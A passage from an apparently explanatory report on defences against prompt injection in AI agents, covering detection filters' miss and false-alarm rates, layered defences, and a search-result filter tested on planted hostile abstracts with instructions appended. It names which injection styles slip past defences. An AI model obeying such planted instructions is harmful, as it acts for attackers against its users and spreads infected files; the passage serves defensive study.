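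A filter that rarely raises false alarms can still miss many injected instructions. The two versions of Prompt Guard 2, a filter from Meta, flagged less than 1 percent of the harmless AgentDojo results. But in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a separate test of filters, Prompt Guard 2 caught fewer than half of the injected instructions. Filters trained specifically on injections had trouble with harmless text about security, and two of them wrongly flagged 38 and 47 percent of it, compared with 15 percent for Prompt Guard 2. A filter might therefore be more likely to flag a company's training material about prompt injection than injected instructions that resemble a style guide.

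Filters work better as one of several layers of defence, at least against attacks that don't adapt to them. When Ahmed and colleagues tested a combination of defences, the share of attacks that got through was 27.3 percentage points lower than with the best single layer.

### Keeping carriers out of the search results

A company can also try to stop a carrier before it reaches the context window. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) scored each search result on its relevance, signs that someone had manipulated it to rank higher, and how much its text resembled an instruction. The system replaced results with high scores with the next ones on the list.

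They tested it with 300 queries on a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts, in which they planted four kinds of hostile pages. With an ordinary keyword search, the hostile page reached the top ten results in 16 percent of cases, down from 94 percent. Two other search methods showed similar reductions of about 83 percent. The system wrongly removed about 0.6 percent of harmless results and barely changed the quality of the rankings.

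One kind of page, which kept most of a genuine abstract and added an instruction at the end, closely resembled the market analysis in the Word test. With the keyword search, these pages reached the top ten in 76 percent of cases without the defence and 20 percent with it. If a firm could achieve the overall reduction with its own files, the number of new carriers each carrier produced in the made-up example would fall from 1.68 to about 0.28, far below the threshold for spread.

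The experiment doesn't show that this would happen. The attackers couldn't adapt their pages to the defence, and payloads phrased as questions still got through in half the cases with one search method. In a follow-up with two small language models, the researchers couldn't confirm a single successful attack even without the defence, so they couldn't estimate how many attacks it prevented. Controlling search results also doesn't help when Ben attaches the infected file himself.

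The scores would probably improve if the search system had a record of where each page came from. When Zhou and colleagues added a simulated marker of each page's source, the system caught every hostile page in the data they used to set its threshold. They left the marker out of their main results because it came from how they built the test, and a real search system would have this information only if somebody had recorded it.
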